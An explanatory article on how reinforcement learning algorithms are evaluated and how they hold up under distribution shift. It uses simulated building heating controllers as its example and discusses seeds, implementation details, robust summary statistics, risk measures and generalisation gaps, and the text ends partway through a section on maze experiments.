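# Measuring how reinforcement learning algorithms hold up under distribution shift

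## How reinforcement learning agents are trained, scored and exposed to change

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward based on what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have trained agents to play board games and video games, move simulated robots and run the heating in buildings. They usually score an agent in the environment where it learned. Outside the laboratory, that environment rarely stays the same. For example, a building may get new tenants or more insulation, or the winter may be unlike those in the simulator. Robustness is how well an agent maintains its performance under a stated set of such changes.

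### A heating controller

For *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 simulated buildings for training and comparing RL agents. The simplest are small single-zone houses with one unit for heating and cooling. In such a house, the agent receives an observation at each time step: the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and humidity, the time and date, and the energy the unit has just used. It then chooses an action, here a pair of numbers that set how warm the air leaving the unit should be and how fast it should flow. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the work discussed below, it is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

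The state is the full condition of the house, including things no sensor reports, of which the heat stored in the walls matters most. If two houses are both at 20°C when the heating stops, the one with cold walls will cool much faster than the one with warm walls. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating and ventilation control, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) explain that designers therefore add recent measurements, calendar features and forecasts to the agent's input. The aim is to bring the input closer to a true state, one that makes the earlier history unnecessary for predicting what happens next.

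After each action comes the reward. For a house with one zone, the formula that Taboga and colleagues use reduces to

$$r_t = -\frac{(T_t - T_t^{*})^2}{\tau_T} - \frac{w_E}{\tau_E}\,E_t$$

where $T_t$ is the room temperature, $T_t^{*}$ the target, $E_t$ the energy used per square metre, and $w_E$ the weight on saving energy. The constants $\tau_T$ and $\tau_E$ keep the two terms at a similar size from one building to the next. Because of the square, a room two degrees off target costs four times as much as a room one degree off. Other designers choose differently. A typical reward in the review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues charges for energy at the current tariff and penalises temperature only outside a comfort band, so a room that drifts within the band costs nothing. The same behaviour can score well under one formula and badly under the other.

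An episode is a stretch of interaction with a beginning and an end, for example one simulated winter. The return is the sum of the rewards in it, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and always below 1. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps further off counts for about 37 percent as much. (For an episode that ends, the rewards after the end are zero.) Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted return in an environment $M$:

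$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, M}\,[\,G_0\,]$$

The expectation averages only over what is random within $M$, such as the weather, the occupants and the agent's own random choices. A policy can therefore score best by this formula and still be useless in the house next door.

### Algorithms, trained agents and two kinds of seed

Four learning procedures, or algorithms, recur in the experiments on robustness. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN (deep Q-network) for video games. DQN trains a network to estimate the return from each available action, and picks the action with the highest estimate. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is the synchronous version of a method from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016). A "critic" estimates the expected return from the present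 state, and an "actor" makes actions more likely when they turn out better than that estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), keeps the actor and critic but removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20 percent, in one round of updates. SAC (soft actor-critic), from *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, the randomness in the agent's choices.

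DQN needs a short list of actions (off, low, high), whereas A2C and PPO can set a temperature on a continuous scale and SAC is built to do so. A2C and PPO learn from experience that the current policy has just collected, while DQN and SAC store old experience and reuse it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a comparison on a simulated data centre in which SAC reached stable performance with roughly a tenth of the data that PPO and a related algorithm needed.

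Running PPO once on the heating task produces a trained agent, which is a network with one set of weights. Running it again produces a different agent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running RL experiments, compares an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each agent to an individual animal. Testing one agent is not enough to describe the algorithm, just as watching one rat in one maze is not enough to describe the subspecies. According to the guide, agents from the same algorithm differ because their networks start from different random weights and each agent then trains on a different stream of data.

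In software, this randomness comes from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. A training seed fixes the randomness of a training run, and an evaluation seed fixes the randomness of a test on a trained agent, such as which weather the simulator draws. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure variation across training runs separately from variation across repeated episodes of one fixed policy.

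It is easy to overstate a result by confusing the number of test episodes with the number of training runs. Suppose an experimenter trains five PPO controllers and tests each on 20 simulated winters. The 100 returns measure those five controllers fairly well but are much weaker evidence about PPO in general, and testing on 2,000 more winters would not change that. Whether test episodes or training runs matter more depends on the decision being made. A landlord about to install one particular controller needs to see it tested in many winters, while an engineer choosing between PPO and SAC for the next hundred houses needs many training runs of each.

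### The usual report

In most papers on RL algorithms, the experimenters train a few agents per algorithm, plot return against training time as a learning curve, and report the average return from near the end. Patterson and colleagues show a learning curve for a single agent in a small maze, where reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0, with a discount of 0.99 per step. The curve starts just under 0.2 because the agent happens to reach the goal early. It then drops to nearly zero while the agent wanders through a very long episode, and ends around 0.84 to 0.86, which corresponds to reaching the goal in 15 to 17 steps.

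Haarnoja and colleagues trained five agents per algorithm on simulated robots, ran one test episode every 1,000 steps, and plotted the mean return with a band from the worst agent to the best. They switched off the agents' random choices during tests and plotted reward alone, although SAC, one of the algorithms tested, also maximises entropy. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO using three seeds on each of seven simulated robot tasks, and scored each run by its last 100 episodes. They rescaled the scores and averaged all 21 runs into one number, which was 0.82 for the version they preferred. For one comparison of learning speed on Atari games, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged the best five of 50 training runs with different learning rates, so the result reflects a good deal of selection.

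Even the way rewards are summarised can change which algorithm ranks first. When Schulman and colleagues averaged reward over the whole of training on 49 Atari games, PPO came first in 30 and a rival algorithm, ACER, in 18. When they averaged it over only the last 100 episodes, ACER came first in 28 and PPO in 19. Both summaries are valid, since the first favours fast learning and the second a good final policy.

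These designs are suited to measuring how well an algorithm learns a given task. They estimate $J_M(\pi)$ in the environment $M$ that supplied the training data, though an average over three or five runs may be a poor estimate even of that. A curve that flattens at a high value shows that further training has stopped improving the policy in $M$, but not how the policy would perform in a different environment.

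Studies of building control follow the same pattern. Taboga and colleagues say a typical study picks a single building, connects it to a simulator, and shows that an agent saves energy while keeping people comfortable. They add that policies trained in one building rarely transfer to others. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11 percent of the RL studies it covered had run an agent in a real building.

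### When the environment changes

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training data. Distribution shift occurs when the two distributions differ. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) note in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* that a shift can lower accuracy in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and expected return in reinforcement learning.

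For RL the definition needs more care, because an agent's data vary all the time even when the process generating them stays the same. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift as a difference between two situations in the joint distribution of state, observation, action, next state and reward, given the same policy weights. This requires a change in the process that generates the interaction, which could be in the starting conditions, the sensors, the machinery that carries out the policy, the dynamics or the reward. In the paper's example, obstacles in a grid move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The picture changes at every step, but there is no shift because the rule stays the same. There would be a shift if the rule were replaced with random moves or moves of two cells.

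The environment without any shift is called the nominal environment. A test is in-distribution when its conditions come from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when the training distribution did not contain them. For example, if a heating agent is trained on simulated Stockholm winters, a test on a new winter from the same weather generator is in-distribution, even though the agent has never seen those particular days, while a test in Arizona is OOD. *ADAPT* (2026), a study of heating and cooling control, includes such transfers between Stockholm and Arizona and between summer and winter.

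Whether conditions are OOD depends on the agent's training as well as on the weather. January is OOD for an agent that trained only on summers, but not for one that trained on whole years with the date among its observations. In a study summarised by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, Brandi and colleagues tested a trained heating agent in four scenarios with different weather, occupancy and temperature requirements, and it saved 5 to 12 percent of heating energy. This is good evidence for those four scenarios in that simulated office building, but it supports a claim of robustness to shift only to the extent that the scenarios fell outside what the agent had trained on. It also does not show how the agent would perform with, say, a leaking wall.

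### Why a small change can grow

Distribution shift is further complicated in RL because an agent's action helps determine the next state, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect which photograph it receives next.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described the effect during training. If moving left currently looks best, the new training data come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, and if the preference switches to moving right, they come mostly from the right. They warned that such feedback could leave the network stuck in a poor solution or make learning diverge, and DQN stores old experience partly to reduce this feedback. Freezing the weights after training ends the learning, but the agent's actions still affect which states it meets next. Suppose the real house leaks more heat than the simulated one. Evening settings that suited the simulator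 leave the room a little cool, and the walls lose heat overnight. In the morning the agent meets a cold room with cold walls, a combination it rarely saw in training, so its choice is close to a guess, and a bad guess leads to a state even less like those it trained on.

Suppose, for illustration, that each quarter-hour step carries a 1 percent chance of putting the house into conditions the agent handles badly, and that the agent then stays stuck there until midnight. It will spend an average of about 35 of the day's 96 steps in those conditions. If each error affected only its own step, as a classifier's does, the average would be about 1.

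That sum depends heavily on the assumption that the agent stays stuck. Many controllers recover: when the room gets cold, the policy heats harder and the disturbance dies out. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a trial of heating control in housing where errors stayed contained. The RL agent relied on a simplified physical model whose parameters it estimated on site. Some estimates drifted to unrealistic values, including a negative coefficient for the heat gained from sunlight. The model's physical structure still kept the control from becoming erratic, and the agent saved energy. The effects of a shift can therefore compound or fade, and the size of the change alone does not determine which.

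That agent also kept learning after installation and adjusted its strategy within one or two days. Adaptation is recovery through experience gathered after a shift, which differs from a frozen policy coping immediately. If a test's description omits whether the weights could still change, readers cannot tell which of the two was measured.

### A changed house and a gap in the data

Researchers also use the phrase "distributional shift" for a problem in offline RL, where an agent learns from a fixed log of past interaction and cannot try anything out. The shift arises because the learned policy departs from its training data, and it can occur even when the environment stays the same. Suppose an old controller never ran a house's fan above half speed. A policy trained on that controller's log may come to favour full speed because its network predicts a high return there, even though the log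 contains no data to test that prediction. The policy can then perform badly in the same house that produced the log.

Wibowo and colleagues treat this as a problem of data coverage rather than distribution shift. They also distinguish distribution shift from the ordinary drift in an agent's data as its policy improves, such as the swing from left to right in the Atari example. Under their definition, a shift has occurred only if the two situations would generate different interactions even with the policy's weights held fixed. For the fan controller they would not, so its failure is not evidence about robustness to a changed environment.

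Both problems can occur together, as when an agent learns from the logs of one house and is then used in another. A low return in the second house is not enough to identify the cause. Testing the same agent in the first house helps, because any shortfall there existed before the environment changed. The additional loss in the second house is due to the move, though gaps in the log may well have made that loss larger.

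## What average scores and learning curves leave out

To measure how much a change of house lowers an agent's return, an experimenter compares its return in the new house with its return in the old one. The comparison can only be as good as the old figure. Published figures for RL algorithms are often poor even when the environment stays the same, because many rest on three or five training runs and most combine the results of very different agents into a single average.

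### A handful of runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a running task for a simulated two-legged robot. All ten used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), the predecessor of PPO, with identical settings except for the training seed. They then split the agents into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016, meaning that chance alone should very rarely produce a gap that large between two groups trained the same way, as these were.

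There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so one striking split shows only that such a gap can occur. To measure how common such gaps are, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, took 42 runs of DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm for continuous actions), repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and tested for a difference. Both groups came from the same algorithm, so any difference the test detected was a false alarm. At the usual threshold, a correct test raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. With five runs per group, the rate was slightly above 5 percent for Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, and about 10 percent for a test based on the bootstrap (explained below). These rates are less alarming than the TRPO example on its own, but at a 10 percent rate, ten independent comparisons have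 about a 65 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Small experiments also miss real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. With five seeds each, the average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test showed no significant difference. If the true gap were as large as the observed one, a test with five seeds would miss it 51 percent of the time, and a test with ten seeds would miss it 19 percent of the time. When they ran ten seeds, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

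A standard formula gives the number of runs each algorithm needs:

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, applies the formula to runs with a $\sigma$ of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per algorithm, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds needed. Estimates of $\sigma$ from a pilot study of five runs tend to be too low. In one example from Colas and colleagues, a bad but plausible underestimate cut the recommended number of runs from 17 to 7. They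 advise at least 20 runs in the pilot.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) estimates that five runs on each of about 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor. Few researchers have that much computing time, so Agarwal and colleagues studied Atari 100k, a smaller benchmark that gives an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Researchers rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, average each game's scores over the runs, and report the median across games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five published algorithms 100 times each, then drew small sets from those runs to see how much the median varied by chance.

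The median score across games depended heavily on luck. The algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published medians rank OTR higher. The median is also biased when there are few runs, because noise in each game's average score changes which game falls in the middle. For another algorithm, SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, which is over a third of its 0.08 lead over a rival. The researchers concluded that medians on this benchmark need 50 to 100 runs.

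"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" re-examines results on Procgen, a set of 16 games. It estimates the chance that a run of a newer algorithm beats a run of the older one its developers claimed to improve on. For several pairs the chance was only 50 to 70 percent, and for one it was 40 to 50 percent. A 60 percent chance can reflect a real improvement that is small compared with the spread between runs, so most of these claims may still be true. This measure doesn't support the claim for the pair at 40 to 50 percent.

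### An algorithm and its code

Implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently, and extra runs do not solve this problem. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the implementation that scored lowest on HalfCheetah scored highest. Settings can matter even more. PPO averaged 2,790 on Hopper with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one that is also common in the literature.

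*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examines whether implementation details explain why PPO outperforms TRPO. The usual explanation was clipping, PPO's method of discouraging large changes to the policy. But the standard PPO code also contained nine adjustments that the original paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate over time. The team compared standard PPO and TRPO with two new versions, PPO without such adjustments and TRPO with them, and trained at least 80 agents for each average. The table gives the mean returns with 95 percent confidence intervals.

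| Simulated robot | TRPO | TRPO with adjustments | PPO without adjustments | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 (2,709–2,873) | 3,050 (2,976–3,126) | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) |
| Hopper | 2,043 (1,948–2,136) | 2,466 (2,381–2,549) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) |
| Humanoid | 586 (576–596) | 1,030 (979–1,083) | 674 (656–695) | 806 (785–827) |

Without the adjustments, PPO's lead over TRPO disappears on Walker2d and shrinks from 470 to 99 on Hopper and from 220 to 88 on Humanoid, so most of the lead came from the adjustments. Engstrom and colleagues go further and say that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect on reward when the adjustments are equal. Their Humanoid results contradict this, since TRPO with adjustments beat PPO by 224 and the intervals are far apart. Part of that gap may come from tuning, because they searched for the best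 combination of adjustments for TRPO but used the standard one for PPO.

Another experiment ran PPO with the adjustments but without clipping. The average score was about the same as full PPO's on Hopper and Humanoid but fell from 3,292 to 2,867 on Walker2d, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) overstates the similarity when it describes the result as indistinguishable from full PPO. A larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), ran more than 250,000 experiments on five simulated control tasks and found that the distribution of an untrained agent's actions is also influential, a detail few had considered.

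According to the economics survey, the most consequential detail is how the code handles the end of an episode. If a robot falls over, no more reward can follow, so the value of the next state is zero. If a simulated winter stops on 31 March, the house still needs heating on 1 April, so later rewards still count. Code that sets the next state's value to zero in both cases trains the critic on a wrong target at every time limit.

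Such details could easily distort a comparison of robustness. One of the nine adjustments clips observations to a preset range. If a faulty thermometer reports 400°C, a network with clipping receives a much smaller value than one without it. PPO might then appear more robust than TRPO to sensor faults, even though the difference comes entirely from a preprocessing step that either algorithm could use.

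### Summaries that one lucky run cannot dominate

Suppose algorithm A scores 10 in seven of its eight runs and 90 in the eighth, while algorithm B scores 17 in all eight. A has the higher mean, 20 against 17. B has the higher interquartile mean (IQM), which averages only the middle half of the scores, 17 against 10. The IQM is the better guide to what one more run of each would produce. But a team that can train eight controllers in a simulator, test them all and install the best one should choose A.

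The IQM also leaves out rare disasters. If B's eighth run had scored −60, its mean would drop to about 7, but its IQM would stay at 17. Patterson and colleagues found occasional catastrophic runs of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. Some agents flew off into space in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and some in a grid with a cliff learned to jump off it at the start of every episode. Discarding those runs would hide the most important fact about the algorithm. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend the IQM mainly for collections of games, where it keeps very easy and nearly impossible games from dominating the result. Agarwal and colleagues proposed it for that use, pooling the runs from all the games before trimming, and showed that it needs far fewer runs than the median.

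Experimenters should report a confidence interval with whichever summary they use. The bootstrap estimates one by treating the available runs as a stand-in for all possible runs. It draws $N$ runs at random with replacement from the original $N$, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and then recomputes the summary. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form a 95 percent confidence interval. The stratified bootstrap draws separately within each game, so every resample covers all the games equally.

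Resampling works much better with many games, because three runs on one task allow only ten different resamples, ignoring order, whereas three runs on each of 26 games allow $10^{26}$. Agarwal and colleagues checked the stratified intervals against 200 runs of DER and found them reliable from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs, but for a single task, so the two recommendations do not conflict. A heating controller in one building is also a single task, so the 20-run minimum applies.

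No resampling method can reveal a kind of failure that is absent from the original sample. Patterson and colleagues describe a small navigation task, PuddleWorld, in which about 5 percent of DQN runs fail badly. A sample of ten runs will contain no failures about 60 percent of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$). Every bootstrap resample will then also contain only successes, so the interval will be narrow and wrong. In this task, accurate bootstrap intervals required about 20 runs, and a good estimate of the mean required 30.

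Even a correct confidence interval describes only the average. As the number of runs grows, the interval shrinks towards zero width, but the agents vary as much as before. The same guide describes 1,000 DQN agents trained on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill. The mean return was about −425, but most agents scored about −450 and some about −250. A landlord who will own one agent needs a tolerance interval, a range that contains a stated share of all agents (say 90 percent) with stated confidence. Adding runs does not shrink this interval to zero width, because it describes the variation among agents.

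A performance profile avoids choosing a single number. For each score $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that do better, over $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the score $x_{m,n}$ exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. In the original example, all of B's runs score above 15 and none above 20, while an eighth of A's score above 15 and the same eighth above 20. The two profiles cross, so the ranking depends on what score the user needs. Agarwal and colleagues found such crossings on Atari, where the algorithm IQN appeared better than Rainbow at reaching twice the human score or more, but worse at reaching lower scores.

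These tools have spread beyond games. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, reports IQMs, stratified bootstrap intervals and performance profiles for data throughput, and treats two algorithms as clearly separate when their 95 percent intervals do not overlap. That rule works in only one direction, because two intervals can overlap even though the difference is real. Patterson and colleagues recommend an interval for the difference itself, with the algorithms facing matched conditions:

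$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

If both controllers face the same simulated winter, a harsh winter lowers both returns. This makes their covariance positive, so the difference between them is easier to see. The agent and the environment need separate seeds for this to work. If they share one seed, a slightly larger network draws more random numbers at initialization, and the two controllers then face different weather.

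### Measuring spread and risk

Besides variation across training runs and across repeated episodes, Chan and colleagues look at variation over time within a single training run. In each case they measure dispersion, the width of the distribution, and risk, the badness of its worst part. Their measure of dispersion is the interquartile range, the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Their measure of risk is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance:

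$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\,]$$

$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the score that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, and CVaR is the average outcome at or below it. When seven of B's runs score 17 and one scores −60, the interquartile range is zero, as if the runs were identical, but the CVaR for the worst eighth is −60. Estimating risk measures takes plenty of data, because the worst eighth of eight runs is a single run.

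Chan and colleagues measure variation over time by applying CVaR to the change from one evaluation to the next, which detects sudden drops. They also apply it to the drawdown, the fall from the highest return so far, which detects slow declines as well.

In tests on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per algorithm and task, SAC and a similar algorithm called TD3 had the best median performance during training. After training, however, both ranked relatively poorly for reliability across repeated episodes. The reliability measures were divided by each algorithm's median performance, so the high scores themselves do not explain the poor rankings. But the summary gives average ranks, which do not show whether the loss of reliability was large or trivial.

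Other papers have used the measures from Chan and colleagues. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses them to study how the choice of reward affects agents that defend computer networks. In *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of epidemic control, the algorithms' mean rewards were too close and the simulation too noisy to tell the algorithms apart. The study ranks them first on epidemic-specific measures, then on those measures combined with Chan and colleagues'. It treats the close match between the two rankings as further confirmation, but some agreement was inevitable because both rankings use the epidemic measures.

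### Why a flat curve can mislead

A learning curve contains more information than a final average, but plotting one involves more choices, such as whether to average over agents. If agents occasionally collapse and recover at different times, the mean of 50 agents barely dips. Patterson and colleagues plotted the mean curve of 50 DQN agents on Mountain Car and the curve of the agent with the median overall score. The single agent's performance was considerably more erratic. Averaging each agent's recent episodes smooths the curve further and can hide a brief collapse.

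The experimenter also chooses which point on the curve to report, and some papers give the best evaluation during training instead of the last. If an agent's true performance is constant and ten evaluations of it carry independent, normally distributed errors, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Agarwal and colleagues found that this kind of choice had reversed a published ranking. CURL appeared better than another algorithm, DER, but CURL's developers had used a protocol based on maximum scores. Under the same protocol, DER scored far above CURL's reported scores.

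Tuning creates a similar bias. Let $\bar{G}_h$ be the average return over a few runs with settings $h$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_h \bar{G}_h\Big] \;\ge\; \max_h \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{G}_h\big]$$

If 100 settings are equally good, the highest of their 100 average scores will overstate how good any of them is, and trying 1,000 will overstate it more. Researchers usually correct for this by rerunning the winning settings with new seeds and reporting only those runs. This gives a fair estimate for those settings, but they were still chosen for that task. Patterson and colleagues point out that an operator cooling a real data centre may be unable to try even a handful of settings. In that case, a score obtained by tuning in the simulator depends on tuning that the operator can't do.

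One case study shows how much undocumented details and seed selection can change reported results. Researchers tried to reproduce Haarnoja and colleagues' comparison of SAC and DDPG on HalfCheetah, using 30 runs instead of the original five. SAC's mean return came out lower than published. The code repository contained examples in which the agent takes random actions for its first 10,000 steps, which the original paper does not mention. Adding this phase brought the mean close to the published one, but the band from the worst run to the best was still wider. Selecting the best five of the 30 seeds brought the band closer too.

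This does not prove that the original experimenters picked favorable seeds, because a band from worst to best score widens as runs are added. For normally distributed scores, its expected width is about 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 4.1 with 30, so five runs would give a narrower band even without selection. The result for DDPG is firmer. With better settings, DDPG did much better than in the original paper, and it was at least competitive with SAC on this task when neither algorithm had the random phase.

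A limit on episode length can also make an algorithm look better than it is. In Mountain Car, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until the car reaches the top. If the simulator resets the car after 200 steps, no episode can score below −200, however badly the agent performs. The reset also gives a stuck agent a fresh start. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits made its average score look better and its runs look more alike.

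A learning curve can flatten because the agent has settled on a poor solution. In Swimmer, a simulated robot in a fluid, Henderson and colleagues found that an agent can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The curve looks like successful training, and readers need a video to see that the agent is not really swimming. In Hopper, DDPG agents settled for staying upright until time ran out, which earns a bonus at every step. Running more seeds would confirm that these curves are flat but would not show why.

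### When the order of the returns matters

Shuffling an agent's returns leaves their mean, IQM, interquartile range, CVaR and performance profile unchanged. Fujimoto and colleagues constructed an example in which the order matters. Three hypothetical agents, each with an average return of 10, act in an environment that drifts increasingly far from the training conditions. Agent 1's returns never decline, Agent 2's decline slowly, and Agent 3's start as the highest of the three and end as the lowest.

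Suppose Agent 1 scores 10 throughout, Agent 2 falls steadily from 12 to 8, and Agent 3 falls steadily from 16 to 4. All three have a mean and an IQM of 10, because a steady decline is symmetrical around its midpoint. Their interquartile ranges differ, but Agent 3's would be the same if it had improved from 4 to 16. Of the measures above, only those that follow returns over time show the direction of change. By the last episode, the drawdown is 0 for Agent 1, 4 for Agent 2 and 12 for Agent 3.

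Chan and colleagues used drawdown for training curves, but it can also be applied to a finished agent in use. Even with drawdown, their tests of finished agents would not have revealed a decline like Agent 3's, because the environment stayed the same. Fujimoto and colleagues make this criticism and propose treating returns after training as a time series while the environment shifts.

They call Agent 3 the least desirable of the three. With the numbers above, whether that is right depends on how long the agent will be used. Agent 3 averages 13 over the first half, against 11 for Agent 2 and 10 for Agent 1, so an owner who plans to replace the controller halfway through should prefer it. The example is invented, so it shows that equal averages can hide a decline, but not how often they do.

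### A precise estimate of the wrong quantity

Suppose an experimenter estimates an agent's expected return in the training environment $M$ and uses the estimate $\hat{J}$ to predict its return in a different environment $M'$. The error has two parts:

$$\hat{J} - J_{M'}(\pi) = \underbrace{\big[\hat{J} - J_M(\pi)\big]}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\big[J_M(\pi) - J_{M'}(\pi)\big]}_{\text{effect of the change}}$$

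More data and better statistics reduce sampling error but not the effect of a distribution shift. Suppose an experimenter trains 1,000 heating controllers whose returns in the simulator have a standard deviation of 5. The 95 percent confidence interval for their mean return is about ±0.3. If a leaking wall lowers the average return by 20, a prediction for the leaking house based on the simulator mean will be about 20 too high, and the narrow interval will make it look trustworthy.

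The ranking of two algorithms can be wrong in the same way. PPO may beat SAC in the simulator by a statistically clear margin and still lose to it in the leaking house. The experimenter has to test both algorithms there to find out. Small samples then become a problem again, because the loss is a difference between two averages, which is noisier than either average unless the tests share their random conditions.

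## Testing agents in environments they were not trained in

Testing how well PPO performs in unfamiliar houses requires houses that were not used in training, and enough of them that the result does not depend on one house with an odd leak. The standard method, which comes from supervised learning, is to generate many environments, train on some and test on the rest. For example, an agent could train in 5,000 of the 6,000 simulated buildings of Taboga and colleagues and be tested in the other 1,000.

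### The generalisation gap

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give this method a formal basis. Each environment $M_c$ in a collection has a context $c$, which may be a seed, an ID number or a list of physical parameters. The context determines everything about the environment except the available actions, and it stays constant during an episode. A policy's score on a set of contexts $C$ is its average expected return over them:

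$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\,[\,J_{M_c}(\pi)\,]$$

The generalisation gap is the difference between the scores on the training and test sets:

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = J_{C_{\text{train}}}(\pi) - J_{C_{\text{test}}}(\pi)$$

"Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no training in the test environments and no data from them beforehand.

A small gap between training and test scores does not always mean that a policy generalises well. A policy that acts at random scores equally badly on both sets, so its gap is about zero. An overfitted controller can also have no gap if the test houses are easier to heat. Conversely, a policy that generalises well can have a gap if electricity costs more in the test houses, because this lowers every policy's return. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging algorithms mainly by their test scores, with the gap as a supplement.

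They do see a use for the gap when algorithm A has a higher test score but a much larger gap than B. They might choose B for a new setting because its performance is less likely to differ from its performance in training. This reasoning holds only if a small gap on one set of test environments predicts a small gap on the next. A is better for houses like those in the test.

### Mazes and CoinRun

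In 2018, most RL papers reported returns only from the training environment, and several groups began measuring how well agents performed outside it. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) built grid mazes in which an agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. Each level's number determined its starting layout, and the highest possible return was 2.1 in every maze. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels with A3C, the asynchronous algorithm that A2C is based on, and tested them on separate levels.

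In the simplest mazes, the best agents in all four groups reached 2.1 on their training levels. On the test levels, agents with convolutional networks scored −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1, ordered from fewest training levels to most. The training scores alone could not have distinguished the worst group from the best. Agents with fully connected networks also reached 2.1 in training but scored lower on the test levels, at −0.6, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.9. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so what it learns about an object in one corner also applies in the others, which suits a maze where an object is worth the same in any position.

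The researchers also tested how much the agents could memorise by giving each object in the training levels a 50 percent chance of having its reward reversed, with the reversals fixed for each level. This left no general rule to learn, so agents could succeed only by remembering individual mazes. Agents still earned about 2.0 on 1,000 such levels and 1.2 to 1.3 on 10,000, while their test scores stayed slightly below zero.

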